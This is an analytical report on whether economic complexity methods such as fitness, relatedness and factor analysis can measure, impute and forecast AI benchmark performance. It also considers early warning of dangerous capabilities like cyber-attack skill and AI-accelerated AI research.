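Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether tests of paid professional work measure something that academic tests don't. The data came from a leaderboard on July 6, 2026. Of 421 model configurations, 96 had results on all 12 benchmarks. Some configurations were the same model with different reasoning settings. Zhu classed four of the benchmarks as economic, including GDPval, a test of professional tasks.

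Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both supported keeping one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the chance threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the economic benchmarks therefore had no factor of their own. They did group together when Zhu extracted three factors, but neither method supported extracting that many.

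Then Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance. Three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically significant improvement. The improvement remained when Zhu kept only one configuration per model, but it appeared only with linear prediction methods. Methods based on decision trees predicted better from the average.

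The two results are compatible because an additional pattern can be too weak to pass the test for a separate factor and still improve predictions slightly. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the academic benchmarks, so the additional information was not specific to professional work.

Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. After Zhu adjusted the scores for it, this factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. A drop is plausible because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, which makes abilities look more closely linked than they are among models of the same age.

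### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI accepts the single scale and uses item response theory to place models and benchmarks on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope. This is the two-parameter formula introduced earlier, but it gives the score on a whole benchmark instead of the chance of passing one question. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

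The method can compare two benchmarks even if no model has taken both, as long as other benchmarks connect them. Suppose three benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. An older model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 50% on a middle one. A newer model scores 90% on the middle benchmark and 50% on a new one. Under the formula, a score of 90% means that a model's capability is 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 50% means that the two are equal. The newer model is therefore 22 points more capable than the older one, and the new benchmark is 44 points harder than the old one. The formula predicts that the older model would score about 10% on the new benchmark.

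The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the table of models and benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* now lists 41 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information about how capable a model is.

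The prediction errors contain evidence of specialization, which a single scale can only treat as error. In the original data, Epoch AI found that Claude models did better on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimize for different things.

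### Four axes and the assumptions behind them

A 2026 extension of the index has four axes and is designed to represent these differences directly. Its test-takers also include human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Most people find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse, so no single scale can rank the two tests by difficulty correctly for both.

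Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has a weight for each ability. An S-shaped curve, which starts at the score expected from guessing, converts the weighted sum into a predicted score. Strength in one ability can therefore make up for weakness in another. The developers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, which is closer to Hidalgo and Hausmann's Lego analogy, but the calculation never converged.

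Even the simpler version needed help, because the average test-taker had only about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of axes. The developers added two:

- Human groups follow a fixed order on every ability. For example, experts can't rank below skilled generalists, and a committee can't rank below its own members.
- A new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the previous one, although the data can override this.

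The first assumption alone still left two competing solutions. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and "legacy" question answering. But four runs differed from the other six on how capable the human groups and 18 of the AI models were on agentic tasks.

The extension predicted missing scores much better than a single scale did, so the additional axes contain real information. But the fourth axis consists mainly of old benchmarks that nobody had run on leading models since about mid-2024, so it may reflect when tests were popular as much as it reflects an ability. The way the method divides up mach​ine abilities also depends on an assumption about people, the order of the human groups, though that order seems reasonable.

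### Why the counts disagree

| Study | Models and tests | How it chose a structure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Hull method | 3 correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Comparison of proposed structures | 1 general and 1 narrower factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% threshold | 8 uncorrelated factors |
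| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 groups of questions | Parallel analysis | 5 factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 models, 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | 1 general and 6 benchmark factors |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule | 1 factor |

Some of the disagreement is only about how to describe the same results. In the example with four tests, a general ability plus a specialty is mathematically the same as two separate abilities. Requiring factors to be uncorrelated also tends to spread a general ability across several of them, so Maimon and colleagues' eight skills don't contradict a strong general factor.

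The factors also depend on which tests are included. A factor is something that several tests share, so a capability that only one test measures can't form a factor, however important it is. Adding five more coding tests to a table of results would probably produce a coding factor without any change in the models. Maimon and colleagues used 44 varied tasks, while Zhu used 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79.

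The range of models tested has a similar effect. Suppose release dates account for half the variance in overall level in the four-test example. Among models of the same age, the correlation between tests of different subjects then falls from 0.55 to 0.34, and the contrast between mathematics and coding grows from 12% to 22% of the common variance, even though no model has become more specialized.

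The developers of ADeLe, which *Nature* published in 2026, object to factor analysis because its factors shift with the set of models and tests. ADeLe instead rates how much each question demands of 18 listed abilities before scoring any model, so a question's ratings stay the same whichever models take the test. The stability that Maimon and colleagues found only partly answers the objection, because they removed models at random from one collection and did not replace them with a new generation.

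An ability missing from ADeLe's list can't appear in its results. Eighteen kinds of demand also don't imply eighteen separate abilities. If every model that handles one kind of demand well also handles another well, separating the two helps describe the questions but not the models. Fixed ratings and factor analysis therefore serve different purposes, and researchers could combine them by checking whether models' results vary separately on the demands that ADeLe lists.

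### What this means for algorithms that give one score

A strong general factor supports using the Economic Complexity Index or the fitness-complexity algorithm as a ranking. In Hidalgo and Stojkoski's simulations, the index failed when the correlation between capabilities fell to about 0.22. The average correlations between tests in these studies are higher, from 0.56 to 0.79, but a test usually requires several capabilities, so tests can correlate more strongly than the capabilities they measure. Burnell and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.22 between language modeling and reasoning, although with 29 models the true value could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.53.

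The same general factor leaves a more complicated algorithm little room to improve on simple methods. A plain average explained 77% of the variance in Zhu's hidden benchmarks. The improvement over that average came from using several scores per model, which neither of the economists' algorithms provides.

A single score is least informative for models of similar age and strength, which are often the ones people want to compare. Their overall levels hardly differ, so specialties account for more of the variation in their test results. The main division that the Economic Complexity Index finds among such models is therefore more likely to be by specialty than by overall strength.

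## Can these methods predict which task will be mastered next?

When an AI model fails several tasks, neither the Economic Complexity Index nor fitness shows which one it or its successor will pass next. To predict which product a country will export next, economists use relatedness, an estimate of how close the country is to each product it doesn't yet export. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) argues that correctly predicting an event supports a theory better than explaining it afterwards. Trade data allow such a test, because economists can forecast from one year's exports and check the forecast against a later year's.

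### Proximity and density

Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007), in *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, reasoned that if two products need similar skills, infrastructure and institutions, the same countries will tend to export both. They defined the proximity of two products, s and t, as:

φ(s, t) = the smaller of P(s | t) and P(t | s)

P(s | t) is the share of countries exporting t that also export s or, for AI models, the share of models passing t that also pass s. Proximity is the smaller of P(s | t) and P(t | s), which stops very common tasks from looking close to everything. In the earlier table of four models and five tasks, every model that passes t4 also passes t1, but only one of the four models that pass t1 also passes t4, so their proximity is 1/4.

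The proximity of t4 is 0.25 to t1, 0.33 to t2 and 0.50 to t3. It is zero to t5, because no model passes both. Density then measures how much of a task's neighborhood a model already covers:

density(i, t) = Σ φ(s, t) over the tasks s that model i passes / Σ φ(s, t) over all tasks s other than t

For t4, the denominator is 0.25 + 0.33 + 0.50 = 1.08. B passes all three neighboring tasks, so its density is 1. C passes t1 and t2, which gives 0.58 / 1.08 = 0.54, and D passes only t1, which gives 0.23. Of the three models that fail t4, density therefore favors B to pass it next. The same calculation for every failed task gives:

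| | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | passed | passed | passed | 1.00 |
| Model B | passed | passed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model C | passed | 0.70 | 0.54 | passed |
| Model D | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Density is better at comparing models on one task (a column) than at comparing tasks for one model (a row). B's two failed tasks have the same density, so density doesn't show which of them B will pass first. D's density is highest for t5, which only C passes, although t2 looks like the obvious next step because every other model passes it. D's density for t5 is high because t5 has just two neighbors and D already passes one of them.

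When only one model passes a task, density measures only how closely other models resemble that one. B has a density of 1 for t4 because it passes every other task that A passes. If A had passed t4 by luck, the forecast for B would be worthless.

Relatedness gives no forecast for a task that no model has passed. Suppose the table had a sixth task with an empty column. No model would have passed both that task and another, so all its proximities would be zero and its density would be 0/0. Relatedness can therefore forecast that a model will pass a task another model has already passed, but not that it will be the first to pass one.

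### New exports and old ones

Hidalgo and colleagues calculated the proximity between pairs of 775 products. Most pairs were barely related, with 65% below 0.2. Metal products, machinery and chemicals formed a dense core, while products such as fish, garments and tropical crops were nearer the edge.

"The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations" tested whether countries move to nearby products. It took products that each country hardly exported in 1990, with a revealed comparative advantage below 0.5, and compared those that had risen above 1 by 1995 with those still below 0.5. For 79% of products, average density in 1990 was higher in the countries that went on to export the product than in those that didn't. A country's chance of moving into a product within five years was about 15% if its nearest existing export had a proximity of 0.8, and almost zero if the proximity was 0.1.

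These results show a tendency but don't establish that relatedness causes it. A country that exports many products has a high density for nearly every product, and it may also be more likely to add new products of any kind.

Tacchella, Zaccaria and colleagues (2021), in *Relatedness in the Era of Machine Learning*, tested this by comparing the real proximities with scrambled ones, which contain no information about which products are related. Using data on 169 countries and about 5,000 products, they tried to predict which products would go from a revealed comparative advantage below 0.25 to at least 1 five years later. Across all countries together, the real proximities predicted these new exports only slightly better than the scrambled ones.

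An even simpler method ranks products by how much of each a country already exports, so a product with a revealed comparative advantage of 0.2 comes before one with 0.01. Among the 1,000 most confident predictions, it was right more than twice as often as the original density measure. When Tacchella and colleagues instead judged the top ten predictions for each country, density did no better than the simpler method.

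They blame the shortage of data. Estimating the relationships among 5,000 products from about 170 countries produces mostly noise. The shortage can be worse in AI tables, since the one that Zhang and colleagues used had more than 1,000 times as many questions as models.

Two alternatives improved the forecasts. One was boosted decision trees, a machine learning method in which each tree applies a series of tests to a country's exports and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Trees can use combinations of products, and can treat some exports as a sign that a country will not develop a particular product. Tacchella and colleagues report that boosted trees raised precision among the top 1,000 predictions by 350% compared with density.

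The other alternative judged which products were related by comparing the wording of their official descriptions, without using exports. It beat both density and the simple method on the measures that pooled all countries. At least in this test, the labels contained more useful information about which products go together than the export patterns did. This is some evidence against the hope that patterns of success will reveal what labels miss.

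### How often the forecasts are right

Forecasts of exports can look excellent if they include products that a country already sells. *Product progression* (Albora, Pietronero and colleagues, 2023) found that when a country exported a product competitively in 1996, it still did so five years later in about 64% of cases. Countries that did not export a product competitively in 1996 were doing so five years later in only 4.7% of cases, and some of those products had been just below the threshold for counting as competitive.

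Albora and colleagues therefore also used a stricter definition of a new export, in which revealed comparative advantage had to be below 0.25 in every year up to 2013 and at least 1 in 2018. Only 2,561 of 411,991 possible pairs of country and product met it, or 0.6%. The forecasts did as follows:

| Method | Share of predictions that were right | Share of new exports found | Share right among each country's top ten |
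|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 3.4% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 3.5% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| Current level of exports | 2.3% | 10.3% | 3.9% |

The boosted trees made 5,865 positive predictions, of which 202 were right. That success rate is about five and a half times that of random guessing, but about 29 in 30 predictions were still wrong. Even among the ten products rated most likely for a country, only 0.6 were correct on average.

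Utkovski and colleagues reported much higher hit rates, mostly because they counted as new any product that a country did not yet export competitively. Under that definition, even random picks were right much more often. Relative to chance, their forecasts did about as well as the boosted trees and the chess forecast.

Bhutan's electrical transformers are an example of what the trees can add. The country exported none until 2016, so a forecast based on its current exports would have ranked them last. Using data up to 2012, the trees gave transformers a much higher probability than most other products that Bhutan didn't export, and the country became a competitive exporter of them about five years later. But Albora and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a success, and the table shows that such successes are rare.

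The forecasts are also vague about timing. Precision rose as the forecast period grew from one year to ten, because countries eventually started to export more of the predicted products. But over longer periods, they also added more products that the method had not predicted.

Excluding a country's own history from the training data improved the boosted trees' forecasts of new exports, raising precision among the top ten forecasts by more than 10%. Albora and colleagues think that an algorithm trained on a country's history learns to recognize the country and repeat its past exports, and that excluding this history forces it to learn how products are related. The result is encouraging for AI, where a new model has no history of its own.

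Governments already use such forecasts. *Vulnerabilities and capabilities in the EU Automotive industry* (2025) applies tree-based forecasts to car-related products in EU countries. The fitness-complexity algorithm can supplement a forecast. *Industry Upgrading* uses proximity to forecast which products a country could easily develop, then uses complexity to choose the most valuable ones.

### Forecasting growth instead of products

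Fitness itself has been used to make forecasts, but of economic growth. Pietronero and colleagues place each country on a chart by its fitness and its income per person. To forecast a country's growth over five years, they look up countries that were once at the same point on the chart and see where they went next. The forecast is reliable when those countries all moved in a similar direction, but not when they scattered.

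Countries with high fitness moved smoothly across the chart, while those with low fitness moved erratically. Pietronero and colleagues compared their errors with those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in percentage points of growth. The second measure gives more weight to large errors:

| Forecast | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness and income, all countries | 2.01 | 2.64 |
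| The same, plus the country's recent trend | 1.97 | 2.60 |
| IMF, all countries | 2.03 | 3.05 |
| Fitness and income, predictable countries | 1.81 | 2.33 |
| Fitness and income, unpredictable countries | 2.26 | 3.00 |

Across all countries, the fitness method and the IMF have practically the same average error. The fitness method did better at avoiding large errors, although its margin of error slightly overlaps with the IMF's. Matching the IMF is impressive for a method with so few inputs, since the IMF has a separate team for each country. The IMF's forecasts were also more accurate for the countries that the fitness method classed as predictable, which suggests that the distinction between predictable and unpredictable countries isn't specific to this method.

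It is less clear how much of this is due to fitness. The chart also uses income, and Pietronero and colleagues don't report how well income would do alone. The regressions by Albeaik and colleagues described earlier suggest that income may account for much of the chart's performance. Even Albora and colleagues, who include Pietronero, write that indices such as fitness have not yet been tested directly.

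The most prominent dispute was over China. As Pietronero and colleagues describe it, the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers argued that growth above 6% rarely lasts much more than a decade, so China's could end abruptly at any time. Pietronero and colleagues replied in 2017 that China's fitness was still high for its income, and forecast several more years of fast growth. The first argument is based on how long fast growth usually lasts and the second on what the country can make, but a single country can't settle which is the better guide.

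### Filling in missing AI scores

For AI models, the closest equivalent to these back-tests is predicting a score that nobody has published. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, by Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research, does this for the gaps in its public table, using a method called BenchPress. It first stretches the scores near 0% and 100%, then predicts each missing one as a sum:

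prediction = overall average + adjustment for the model + adjustment for the benchmark + correction

The two adjustments capture how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is. The correction uses two hidden numbers for each model and two for each benchmark, so it can represent specialties that a single ranking misses.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

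They compared twelve prediction methods, including one that closely resembles density. This method finds the benchmarks most correlated with the target and averages the model's scores on them, giving more weight to stronger correlations. No version of it was among the 15 best combinations of method and settings. Methods that fitted a separate regression line to each neighboring benchmark did about as well as BenchPress, although they left some cells blank. Neighboring benchmarks are therefore useful, but a weighted average of their scores is not the best way to use them.

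Removing all benchmarks that were strongly correlated with the target increased the prediction errors, whereas removing all those in the target's category, such as mathematics, had no detectable effect. Unlike in the trade study, the pattern of scores was more useful than the labels. One reason may be that a category such as mathematics is much broader than a product description.

Model and benchmark names can still improve forecasts if the forecaster has learned what they refer to. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models, its median error was 3.5 points with the names and 4.7 without them. GPT-5.5 may have used the names to infer what the benchmarks required, but it may also have reproduced published scores from its training data.

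Like the growth forecasts, BenchPress can identify which of its predictions are likely to be accurate. A second algorithm estimates the reliability of each prediction from how much data supports it and how much several prediction methods disagree. For the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points.

### From missing scores to new models

Forecasting is harder than filling in a missing score, which belongs to a model that already exists and may resemble later models in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested forecasting on 27 models, using only a few of each new model's own scores and data on models released before it. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

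The improvement is smaller than these numbers suggest, because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with zero error. If ten of a model's 25 scores are known, the median of the 25 errors is the third smallest of the 15 actual prediction errors, so most of those errors are larger than the reported figure. The result with one known score is hardly affected, and is a better guide to how well the method works when little is known about a new model.

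Predictions can fail badly when the new models are stronger than the old ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) examined methods that estimate a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. When it fitted them to the weakest 50% or 70% of models and tested them on the strongest 30%, all but one of the methods that rely on patterns among earlier models did worse than averaging a model's scores on a random sample of questions.

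*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested predictions on successive groups of eight newer models and found that the errors differed substantially between periods. The paper notes that newer models may be trained differently or solve tasks in other ways, and either change could break a pattern that held for earlier models.

The main difference from trade is that AI progress comes mostly from new models, which add new rows to the table. A country keeps most of its factories, workers and institutions from one year to the next, so its row changes slowly. A released model's row hardly changes unless someone changes its tools or prompts. But a developer can train a new model on different data and with different methods, and it may pass many new tasks at once. Density is based on the assumption of short steps from one task to its neighbors, and it gives no information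 about how many steps the next model will take.

Even countries don't always move to closely related products. Hidalgo and colleagues simulated countries that could repeatedly move to any product above a minimum proximity to the ones they already made. With a minimum of 0.65, Chile could not move at all and South Korea spread only slowly, but at 0.55 both eventually reached the core. Huang and Chen also cite evidence that countries sometimes move into products unrelated to their existing exports.

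Even so, recent results are a good starting point for forecasts in both fields. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that predicting the next period's performance from the latest score alone, rather than from the average of all earlier scores, reduced the average error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. Any forecast based on relatedness would have to beat this simple rule to be worth using.

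A fair test would hide all models released after a certain date, calculate density from the older ones, and check which previously failed tasks each developer's next model passed. It should leave out tasks that the developer's previous model had already passed, since including them would make the forecast look more accurate than it is, just as including existing exports does. It should also compare density's predictions with those made by counting how many older models pass each task. In the four-model example, that count would correctly favor t2 over t5 as the next task for D.

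Forecasting success on a task that no model has passed requires information from outside the table. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) asked language models to predict benchmark scores from written descriptions, without running the benchmark. GPT-5's average error was 14.8 points on descriptions from 2025, compared with 23.0 points for always predicting the average score. This is an improvement, but forecasts with an error of 15 points are too inaccurate to predict when models will start to succeed on a benchmark where they all score close to zero.

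Another option is to record each model's success rate on a task instead of only a pass or fail. In trade, small existing exports predicted future success better than the original density measure did, and the equivalent for an AI model is a task that it solves occasionally. A pass/fail table with a 50% threshold gives a model that succeeds in 3 of 80 attempts the same 0 as a model that never succeeds. Success rates would preserve that early sign, and some columns that contain only 0s in the pass/fail table would have nonzero values.

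## Could they give earlier warning of a dangerous capability?

Nobody appears to have tested whether the method of reflections, the fitness-complexity algorithm or relatedness can warn of a dangerous AI capability. Results from similar methods suggest that these algorithms would do little to predict the first model with such a capability, because direct tests already measure partial success. They might be more useful for predicting which model will be the second to have it.

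### What counts as early warning

Suppose the dangerous task is to break into a simulated company network. When a model passes this task, evaluators have detected a capability that already exists. An early warning is a signal from results on other tasks before any model passes this one. If the signal comes on March 1 and the first model passes on September 1, the lead time is six months.

A method that constantly raised alarms would never miss anything, so a method's false-alarm rate also matters. This is the share of cases in which it raised an alarm but the capability did not arrive. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, argues that earlier work on warning signs did not report lead times at a controlled false-alarm rate. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which studies failures within a single response, offers random alarms as a baseline, since some of them precede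 a failure by luck. A monitor deserves credit only for doing better than that baseline.

Even a method with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous capabilities rarely emerge. For example, if models will pass five of 100 dangerous tasks within a year, a method that catches 80% of those five and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95 would raise four correct alarms and about ten false ones.

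The false alarm rate is also hard to measure, because doing so requires many cases in which the capability never appeared. A method with no false alarms in ten such cases could still have a true rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 cases without a false alarm. Howe notes that no public collection of such cases exists.

### The best case for economic complexity methods

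A dangerous task may require several skills, and a model can acquire most of them before it can do the whole task. An invented table of four models shows how relatedness might pick this up:

| | Find a flaw | Write an exploit | Move through a network | Translate a poem | Summarize a contract | Complete an attack | Total | Density for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | passed |
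| Model Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.76 |
| Model R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.65 |
| Model S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.41 |

R passes more tasks than Q, so a plain count makes R the most likely to complete an attack next. Density ranks Q first because Q can move through a network, and the only other model that can do so, P, is also the only one that has completed an attack. The calculation uses no information about what the tasks involve.

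But a warning about Q is possible only because P has already completed an attack. Relatedness gives no forecast for an empty column, so it could not have warned about P. The warning about Q could still be valuable, because P's developer might restrict access to its model while Q's developer might let anyone download its next one.

The fitness-complexity algorithm could also draw attention to a task that only one strong model passes, because it gives such a task a high complexity. That rare success might be the first evidence of a new ability, and a plain average would hide it among hundreds of ordinary results.

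Both algorithms work without a list of dangerous capabilities. If the same few models started to pass tasks that seem unrelated, the pattern would appear in the table even if nobody had been looking for a common cause. However, people must already have written those tasks, and they must then recognize that the shared ability is dangerous.

### Direct tests and partial success

Developers mostly look for dangerous capabilities by testing for them directly, and these tests can also give early warning if they measure progress short of full success. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends choosing a level of capability that would pose severe risks, then designing tests that show when a model is approaching it. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls these "early warning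 evaluations". Each has an alert threshold, and a model that crosses it might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests.

One example is Cooling Tower, a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control network, designed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 1.4 steps on average, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. The partial success therefore came about two months before the full one.

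A pass/fail table would have recorded this partial success as a 0. Opus 4.6 averaged only 0.1 steps when its computing budget was 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) rather than 100 million.

A single case can't establish a false-alarm rate, and another model might complete two steps and then make no progress for years. But it is hard to see how an economic complexity algorithm could have given an earlier warning. The steps of the attack are its prerequisites, and the people who designed the test already knew them. The algorithm would have to infer those prerequisites from scattered results on other tasks.

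### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI also combines tests of a dangerous skill into a single number. Its *Domain-specific ECI* (Epoch Capabilities Index) describes the method. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only benchmarks from that field.

Suppose two benchmarks in a field each have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. We would expect a model with a general index of 150 to score 50% on both. If it scores 73% on both, its index for that field is about 160. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in the field because an estimate from one would be too noisy.

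The general index includes almost no hacking tests, so for the cyber version Epoch AI first fits a new index that includes 34 cyber benchmarks. It then uses the resulting difficulties and slopes to estimate each model's cyber capability.

This procedure makes every field's index rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can't show whether hacking has improved faster than other skills over several years. It can still show a sudden jump, or one developer's models pulling ahead of the others in a particular field.

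Epoch AI found such a jump in June 2026, using about 15 sets of tests. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Anyone extending the trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of skill about seven months too late.

*The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, instead describes the cyber capabilities of current models as following a longstanding trendline, not as an unexpected jump. The two views are partly compatible, because a model can be seven months ahead of a trend that was already rising steeply. Seven months is still a lot of time to lose for people who have to fix software before attackers exploit it.

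The cyber index detects hacking skill but doesn't give advance warning of it, because it requires a model's results on hacking tests. For Mythos Preview, it was also slower than some of the tests it combines. The model went to selected organizations on April 7, and Epoch AI published its analysis on June 11. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, which hid the difference between the two models. The difference became clear once newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym were available. An economic complexity algorithm would not have detected the difference from the saturated benchmarks either.

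The index also combines different skills. Most of its benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, and Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance at exploiting known flaws. It is less clear whether the model was much better at finding them. Organizations that used it reported many more vulnerabilities, but they had also started spending far more on the search. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked, it found just one minor flaw.

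### General progress as an alarm

Anthropic uses a general index to look for a different danger, that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. In the April 2026 system card (model report) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It then fitted separate lines to the earlier and later parts of its own models' trend. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic split the trend.

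Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration, partly because the people behind the main advances said they had made them without significant help from AI. It also noted that the slope reflects how much earlier models contributed to building Mythos Preview. The slope can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on its successors, so the index lags this danger by one generation of models.

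Any method based on test scores would face two further problems. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so its position was uncertain. The estimate also depended on which benchmarks Anthropic included, and a different reasonable choice could have made the jump look larger or smaller.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold for this danger. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model crosses it if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and reports METR's view that AI probably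 caused most of the increase.

Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Outsiders can't fully check either judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

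The April and November conclusions don't necessarily conflict, because progress could have accelerated for other reasons at first and continued because of AI. The index showed the change months before METR attributed it mostly to AI, which is some support for using the index as an alarm. But the index could not identify the cause, which the policy requires.

In simulations by Epoch AI, a similar index reliably detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Real data have been less clear, since METR's range still ran from 1.3 to 3 after about a year.

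The Economic Complexity Index and fitness would both hide general progress, so neither could replace the index here without a fixed reference point, such as the imaginary model described earlier.

### Forecasting dangerous skills from general scores

The most direct test of this idea is a forecast of hacking scores from February 2025. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used two equations:

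general score = c × release date + d

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × general score + b)))

The first is a straight line for the best models at each date. The second is the S-shaped curve used in item response theory. Epoch AI publishes similar curves that convert its general index into an expected score on each benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues tried out the method on 38 older models and six general benchmarks, always predicting later models from earlier ones. They measured error as a root mean squared error, in percentage points:

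| What the forecast used | Error for the best models |
|---|---|
| Release date alone | 12.5 |
| Amount of computing in training alone | 11.9 |
| Date, then Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 |
| Date, then the first principal component of other benchmarks | 8.2 |

Using a general score as an intermediate step therefore improved forecasts based on release dates, and the best general score came from a table of models and benchmarks. This is encouraging for inferring one skill from others, although none of the six benchmarks in this trial measured a dangerous capability.

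They then used the Arena version to forecast scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking competition tasks. They predicted that agents with the best publicly known tools and prompts would score 66% in January 2026. Their best guess for when such agents would reach 90% was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench by April 2026, according to Epoch AI. That was at least eight months before the central forecast and at the edge of the interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because models were starting to use much more computing to reason through problems. They had also noted that their trials covered periods as short as two months, which is little evidence of accuracy over a year or more.

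Even so, the forecast had some value as a warning. A reader in February 2025 would have learned that near-perfect scores were likely within two years. If those scores came in April 2026, the reader would have had at least 14 months to prepare. A general score can therefore indicate well in advance that a skill is coming, even if the predicted date is wrong by most of a year.

METR's time horizons provide another kind of forecast. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures the difficulty of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks by how long they take a human expert. It then fits an S-shaped curve for each AI model, relating task length to the chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

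The length of task that the best models could complete, known as their time horizon, doubled every four months on METR's original set of tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An update in November 2026 added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If the doubling time stayed at four months, the horizon would grow eightfold in a year. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that, for the previous set of tasks, the choice of tasks often made the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by four months either way.

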